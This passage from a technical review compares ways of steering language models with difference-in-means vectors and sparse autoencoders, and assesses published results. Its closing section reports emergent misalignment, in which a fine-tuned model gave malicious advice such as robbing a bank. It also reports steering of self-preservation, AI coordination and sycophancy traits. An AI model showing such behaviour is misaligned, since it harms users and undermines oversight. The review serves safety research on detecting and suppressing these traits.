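h_A ≈ Q h_B + c

A steering vector needs only P, because b cancels when one activation is subtracted from another:

v_B = P v_A

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses a similar map but also adds the constant term, which gives the vector a component that doesn't come from the concept.

To transfer an SAE, Chen and colleagues map B's activation down to A, apply A's encoder and decoder, and map the result back up. Apart from the biases, this gives a new SAE with the weights:

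W_enc′ = W_enc Q

W_dec′ = P W_dec

The transferred SAE is only a starting point. In the transfer from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, unexplained variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the transferred SAE can read and write in at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 activation dimensions, because the smaller model's activations have only 2,304.

Chen and colleagues moved an SAE from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, then trained it further. It reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch. This figure includes the compute used to train the maps for the transfer, but not the compute used to produce the activations. For small dictionaries, training the maps used more compute than it saved.

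Chen and colleagues also moved steering vectors between the two Gemma models to change the language of the models' answers. The transferred vectors worked on average, but depending on the language, they ranged from doing almost nothing to doing about as well as vectors computed in the new model. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better, and vectors for formatting instructions gave weaker results.

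A developer who still has the original contrast set can compute a new vector in seconds, so transferring the old one is most useful when that set is no longer available. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) presents a method for this case. The method represents each direction by its relation to a model's activations on a shared set of anchor texts. A developer can then rebuild the direction in a new model by running the anchor texts through that model, without new examples of the concept.

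### Retraining can lose a feature

A developer who trains a new dictionary from scratch may not find the old features in it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the features in each pair of SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both methods chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

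SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them in Llama 3 8B, and SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42% in Pythia 160M. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Wider SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

Some of the missing features are meaningful. One that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a clear, accurate label in one SAE and no close match in the other. A concept without a close match could still be split across several features. If a control uses three features, and each has an independent 30% chance of reappearing, the chance that all three do is less than 3%.

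If the language model hasn't changed, the developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old feature. Its decoder direction still works as a steering vector, and its part of the encoder still works for clamping. The developer can't rely on this when the language model has changed too.

Continuing to train the old dictionary should preserve more of it than training a new one from a random start. Chen and colleagues found that features moved less during training when training started from a transferred SAE. Borobia and colleagues' results also support this. When they trained SAEs on the same model with different seeds, only 1% to 4% of features matched closely, perhaps partly because they used just 1.5 million training tokens. When they used Wanda to prune 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 67% of features matched between SAEs trained on the original and pruned models. They attribute this to features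 surviving in the model, but both SAEs appear to have used the same seed, which could explain much of the match.

### The same feature can have a different effect

Most tests of old dictionaries measure reconstruction, which can stay the same even when a control stops working. If a developer fine-tunes only the layers above the SAE, the activations at the SAE's layer stay the same on any given text, and so do the reconstruction error and the active features. But the effect of pushing those activations depends on the later layers, which have changed, so the effect could disappear or reverse.

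Borobia and colleagues tested the effects of features by setting them to zero one at a time. Zeroing features with a close match after pruning changed the output by almost the same amount as zeroing features without one (0.695 and 0.696 in the unpruned Gemma 3 1B). They conclude that a feature's survival after pruning doesn't predict its importance. But the procedure they describe doesn't add the reconstruction error back, and that error is probably large enough to make any two groups look the same.

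Chen and colleagues studied a feature in GPT-2 small that deactivates an attention head (one of the units that move information between tokens) in a later layer. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still deactivated a head, but in another test it also increased attention activity, which they couldn't explain. Checking only for the original effect would have missed this increase.

Any control therefore needs new steering tests after the model changes, including a check for side effects. Relabelling is cheap by comparison, at about $26 for 131,072 features at the lower price given earlier. Training the SAE on another 5 million tokens takes about 20 minutes at the speeds assumed earlier, less time than finding new strengths for three controls one test answer at a time.

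## What is gained by combining the two?

A developer can use a contrast set to pick features from an SAE's dictionary, then build a steering vector from those features alone. This requires both a contrast set and a dictionary, so the extra work is worthwhile only if the vector outperforms a plain difference in means. It does in most published comparisons, although several of the gains are small or have other explanations. Most of the experiments measured only success on the target and text quality, not collateral effects.

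### Why the steering vector shouldn't go through the encoder

The obvious way to combine the two is to encode a steering vector with the SAE and see which features are active. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B. The strongest feature had a value of 95.04, and the same feature had a value of 89.06 when they encoded an all-zero vector instead. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both vectors.

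Nearly all of these values came from the encoder's bias. Ordinary activations contain large components that are there whatever the text, and training sets the bias to cancel them. Subtracting one average from another removes those components, but the encoder still adds the bias. Suppose a feature's dot product with the activation is −84 on a positive example and −86 on a negative one, and its bias is 86. The order of the steps then matters a great deal:

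Encode, then subtract: ReLU(−84 + 86) − ReLU(−86 + 86) = 2

Subtract, then encode: ReLU(−84 − (−86) + 86) = 88

Making the steering vector longer doesn't help, because the missing components are still missing.

Another error occurs when features have negative amounts in the vector. Of the features that fired on the corrigibility examples, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative examples, so an accurate description of the vector has to subtract them. The encoder sets these features to zero and can activate the wrong feature instead. In one case, a feature that fired on the negative examples pointed almost opposite to another feature (cosine similarity −0.82) that rarely fired on either the positive or the negative examples. The encoder gave the first feature a value of zero and the second a positive value.

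Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding each activation separately, then subtracting the feature values. This way the encoder receives only ordinary activations, and the differences in feature values can be negative. However, the SAE makes a reconstruction error on both activations in each pair.

### Filtering a difference in means

SDCV, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, introduced, follows this order. It encodes every activation in the contrast set, averages each feature on the two sides, and keeps the k features whose averages differ most. It then rebuilds each activation from those features alone, adds back the SAE's reconstruction error e, and computes an ordinary difference in means. If S is the set of features it keeps, the result is:

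v = Σ (f̄ᵢ⁺ − f̄ᵢ⁻) dᵢ over features in S + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

The last term means that whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct passes through the filter untouched.

A more serious limit is that the filter ranks features by how well they separate the two sides. In the earlier tone example, the formal texts had 2 more units of tone and 1 more of legal vocabulary. If they also had 0.2 more units of baseball, a filter with k = 2 would drop baseball and keep legal vocabulary. So the filter can remove small accidental differences, but it keeps large ones. The dictionary does give developers a list of features they can read and edit by hand. Mayne and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which removing features that looked irrelevant sometimes improved steering.

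The table shows SDCV's results on Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure is the rise in the percentage of answers showing the behaviour, out of 50 prompts.

| Behaviour | Plain difference in means | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38 | 46 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
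| Preferring immediate reward | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Average | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |

Zhao and colleagues compare the plain vector with the best of four values of k for each behaviour, which favours the filter. With the same k for every behaviour, the filter raises the average by at most 3.7 percentage points, or about two answers in 50, and at k = 5,000 it lowers the average slightly. They also apply the filter to linear probes, where it lowers the average at every k, from 17.3 to between 12.3 and 16.3.

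In a test meant to show that the discarded features had been doing harm, adding them back at increasing strength generally made steering worse. But amplifying almost any unrelated component would do the same, so the test doesn't show that these features did much damage at their normal size. The main results include no measure of side effects.

Sparse representation engineering (SRE), from He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, also encodes first but makes its edit inside the SAE. It finds the features that fire only on positive examples (S₊) and those that fire only on negative examples (S₋). While the model runs, it changes each feature value as follows and decodes the result:

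f′ᵢ = fᵢ + k f̄ᵢ⁺ if i is in S₊

f′ᵢ = 0 if i is in S₋

f′ᵢ = fᵢ otherwise

Here k is the steering strength and f̄ᵢ⁺ is the feature's average on the positive examples. The selection rule rejects a feature that fires on every positive example if it also fires on a single negative one, but it accepts a feature that fires on only one positive example and no negative ones. A larger contrast set therefore doesn't necessarily give a better selection.

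On Gemma-2-2B, the refusal rate for 200 harmful requests was 94% without steering, 99% with a plain difference in means and 100% with SRE. A truthfulness score rose from 0.867 to 0.947 with the plain vector and to 0.973 with SRE. Unlike the SDCV study, the SRE study checked the generated text for side effects. Grammar errors per hundred tokens rose from 0.782 to 1.181 with the plain vector and to 0.951 with SRE, less than half the increase. Some of SRE's increase may come from the SAE rather than the steering, because the procedure doesn't add the reconstruction error back. The side-effect measures cover only grammar, readability and variety of wording, so they wouldn't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

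### A test on robots

Robot control provides a clearer measure of success, because a task such as opening a drawer either succeeds or fails. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* compares a plain difference in means with an SAE-filtered one on models that control robot arms. Each contrast set comes from about 15 attempts at a task, divided into successes and failures. The experimenters trained a separate SAE for each task on the same activations, then dropped features that fired on fewer than 0.5% of them. They also dropped features whose averages for successes and failures differed by less than a factor of two. The filtered vector is the sum of the remaining features' decoder directions, weighted by the difference in each feature's averages and scaled to length one.

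The table shows the increase in success rate over no steering, in percentage points, averaged over the tasks in three simulated benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Plain difference in means | SAE-filtered |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, RoboCasa | 2 | 9 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 3 | 10 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 4 | 10 |
| π₀.₅, LIBERO-10 | 4 | 17 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 10 | 15 |
| π₀.₅, MetaWorld | 10 | 8 |
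| π₀-FAST, MetaWorld | 0 | 8 |

The filtered vector did better in six of the seven cases and averaged about 6 points higher across all seven. This is some of the best evidence for filtering, but the experimenters tried strengths of up to 2 for the filtered vector and only up to 1 for the plain one, though both vectors had length one. The plain vector might have done as well at a higher strength. They also chose the best strength for each task using the same attempts they used for the final scores, which inflates both vectors' scores.

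Training the SAE took about one GPU-hour per task, and the study's own method doesn't need one. That method multiplies the activation by a matrix that keeps directions in which successful attempts vary a lot and failed ones don't, and it beat the filtered vector in all seven cases. So a plain difference in means may fall short here mainly because it uses only one direction, and a developer can fix that without an SAE. The experimenters measured only whether the robot completed the task it was steered on.

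### Choosing a vector by what it makes the model write

SDCV and SRE choose features by when they fire, which is a poor guide to what they do. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use the SAE to measure the effects of steering instead. They let a steered model write many short passages, run the text back through the model, and record the average value of every SAE feature. They do the same for unsteered text and subtract:

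y = average f on steered text − average f on unsteered text

In Gemma-2-2B, steering with a feature that fires on months made the model write the digits of years. This feature fires only when the month follows a day, as in "1st of January", so a year is a natural continuation. Steering with a feature for the word "say" increased the activation of the feature for "hello".

Their method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), works backwards from such measurements. They recorded the effects of 50,000 different steering vectors and fitted a linear rule to predict the effects y of any vector x:

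ŷ = xM + b

M has one column for each SAE feature, and the column Mⱼ is the direction that raises feature j most for its length. The vector b holds the changes that the rule predicts whatever the direction. To target feature j, the method uses:

s = Mⱼ / ‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

It then scales s to length one. Chalnev and colleagues describe this as minimising side effects, but nothing in the formula keeps the other features from changing. They also tried solving for a vector that would change only the target, and its average score was 0.120, compared with 0.360 for SAE-TS.

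They attribute the simpler formula's success to how they collected the data. They set the strength of each of the 50,000 vectors so that it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5. A direction that disturbs the model a lot is therefore applied at low strength, so its measured effects are small too. As a result, the fitted rule favours directions that change the target a lot for a given amount of general damage, which is useful but not the same as isolating the target.

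They tested nine topics, such as weddings and London, by steering the model as it continued the words "I think". Another model rated each text for topic and coherence, and the score is the product of the two on a scale from 0 to 1. At the best strength for each method, the averages were:

| Model | Plain difference in means | SAE feature | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |
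| Gemma-2-9B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.338 |

On the smaller model, SAE-TS had the highest score on seven topics. Its largest win was on London, where it scored 0.538 and the other two methods scored below 0.05. On the larger model, the plain vector beat SAE-TS on four topics and tied with it on a fifth.

Part of the gain may come from the second term in the formula, −Mb. Adding this term without a topic raised coherence from 0.64 to a peak of 0.72, and the other two methods didn't include it. Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the increase could be a quirk of the judge, since adding −Mb also fills the text with proper nouns. Coherence was the only side effect that counted in the comparison, although y would have been a natural way to compare how many unrelated features each method changed.

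The measurements take a lot of computation. The model had to generate about 1.4 billion tokens if each of the 50,000 vectors needed 896 passages of 32 tokens, as many as were used to measure individual features. After that, each new target needs almost no work, provided the dictionary has a feature for it. The SAE for Gemma-2-9B had no feature for London alone, so the London target combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

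### Aiming for a whole pattern of features

A concept may show up as a change in how often many features fire, with no single feature to target. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, describes a dataset by the fraction of the time that each feature fires on it. If feature i fires with probability pᵢ on the model's current text and qᵢ on the target text, the mismatch is:

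jᵢ = H((pᵢ + qᵢ)/2) − ½H(pᵢ) − ½H(qᵢ)

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much information one observation of the feature gives about which dataset the text came from. Rates of 90% and 10% in the two datasets give 0.53 bits, while 55% and 45% give 0.007 bits. The method searches for an edit that reduces the total divergence over all features.

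To predict the result of an edit z, a list of amounts to add to the features, it decodes z into a vector v and estimates how v changes each firing rate:

change in pᵢ ≈ αβ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(W_enc v)ᵢ

Here β is a constant. Although v passes through the encoder's weights, the formula leaves out the bias and allows negative values, so it avoids the errors that Mayne and colleagues found. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest for features that fire half the time, so the predicted change is small for features that almost never fire.

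Substituting this estimate into the total mismatch gives a quadratic function:

J(z) ≈ constant + tᵀz + ½ zᵀQz

The vector t records how the mismatch changes with each feature, and the matrix Q records how changes to different features interact. The algorithm adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers J most. For example, if a candidate contributes −4z + z², the best amount is z = 2, which lowers the mismatch by 4. The algorithm skips candidates that would move the firing rates too far from those of a reference collection of text. These steps use stored statistics, so the model doesn't have to generate text, as it does in SAE-TS.

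Morise tested the method by asking models to write a question about a topic while steering them towards one of seven kinds of question, such as those about causes or evidence. A judge classified each question and rated its fluency and format from 0 to 5. For Gemma-2-9B, Morise reports the best result for each kind among settings with a format rating of at least 4.9, so the methods are compared at similar text quality.

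At layer 31, the method produced the right kind of question 94.6% of the time on average, compared with 88.4% for a version of SDCV and 82.0% for a prompt that named the kind. About three quarters of the lead over SDCV comes from questions about scope, where the method scored 92.5% and SDCV scored 59.5%. At layer 20, the two methods scored almost the same, at 86.5% and 85.8%.

The question test has no plain difference-in-means baseline, so it shows that one way of using an SAE can beat another, but not that the SAE was needed. The SDCV baseline also differs from the original by dividing each feature's difference by its variance. The test again measured only two side effects, fluency and format.

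In a separate safety test, Morise examined the ten most influential features chosen by a simpler form of the method. Four fired on text openly about danger, compliance or refusal, and the other six on phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". Choosing features by their predicted effect can find useful ones that a search through labels would miss, but it also makes their other effects harder to guess.

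### One safety problem from both sides

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can give it unwanted traits. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Anthropic used representation control to address unwanted traits, and OpenAI used feature control.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a way to monitor and control character traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method takes a plain-language description of a trait and computes a vector, the difference in mean activations between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait after fine-tuning, and measuring activations along it gives a warning that the trait is growing. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the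 vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination also predicted the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning.

The contrast comes from opposing system prompts. In one pair that *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses for "evil", one prompt asks for malice and harm, and the other asks for answers that are ethical, helpful and focused on human wellbeing. The prompts therefore differ in helpfulness as well as malice, and the vector probably captures both differences.

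OpenAI's researchers didn't choose a trait in advance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code and compared its SAE features before and after. One model, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Their search had four steps:

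1. Run both models on 44 test prompts and record the average value of each of the SAE's 2.1 million features.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
3. Steer with each one, and keep those that make the original model misbehave and the fine-tuned model behave.
4. Read the passages on which the remaining features fire most strongly.

Of the ten features that remained, the most effective activated on speech by morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others concerned sarcasm. The features had different effects, which a single vector for "evil" would hide. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while turning up a satire feature did increase them.

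The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the ordinary test still showed no misaligned answers. The SAE was trained on the base model's activations and needed no retraining for any of this, although Wang and colleagues warn that longer fine-tuning might require other tools.

They report making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler forms of representation engineering. This counts in favour of using SAEs to find out what changed, but it doesn't measure how well each method controls the trait. The problem was also easy, since they already knew about the misbehaviour and could reproduce it at will.

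They tracked incoherence as a side effect. For each feature, they used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, which is a generous limit for a product. A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that had become less active after fine-tuning. The feature with the largest drop is strongly active at the start of every assistant message. Increasing its activation brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested, whereas the other features that restored good behaviour all increased incoherence. This feature resembles Lu and colleagues' difference-in-means vector for the assistant role, so the two approaches may have found much the same control in different ways.

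Anthropic and OpenAI worked on different models, so their results don't show which approach has fewer side effects. Work in 2026 has made persona vectors easier to reuse. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows them through saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, using the same steering strength for each trait throughout. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, against sycophancy without computing a vector for sycophancy. The best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. A small library of role vectors can thus partly substitute for a dictionary, though each vector still needs a new strength for each task. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on 16 factual questions, but the study didn't test the models' general abilities.

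For emergent misalignment, more fine-tuning may be simpler than either kind of steering. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.
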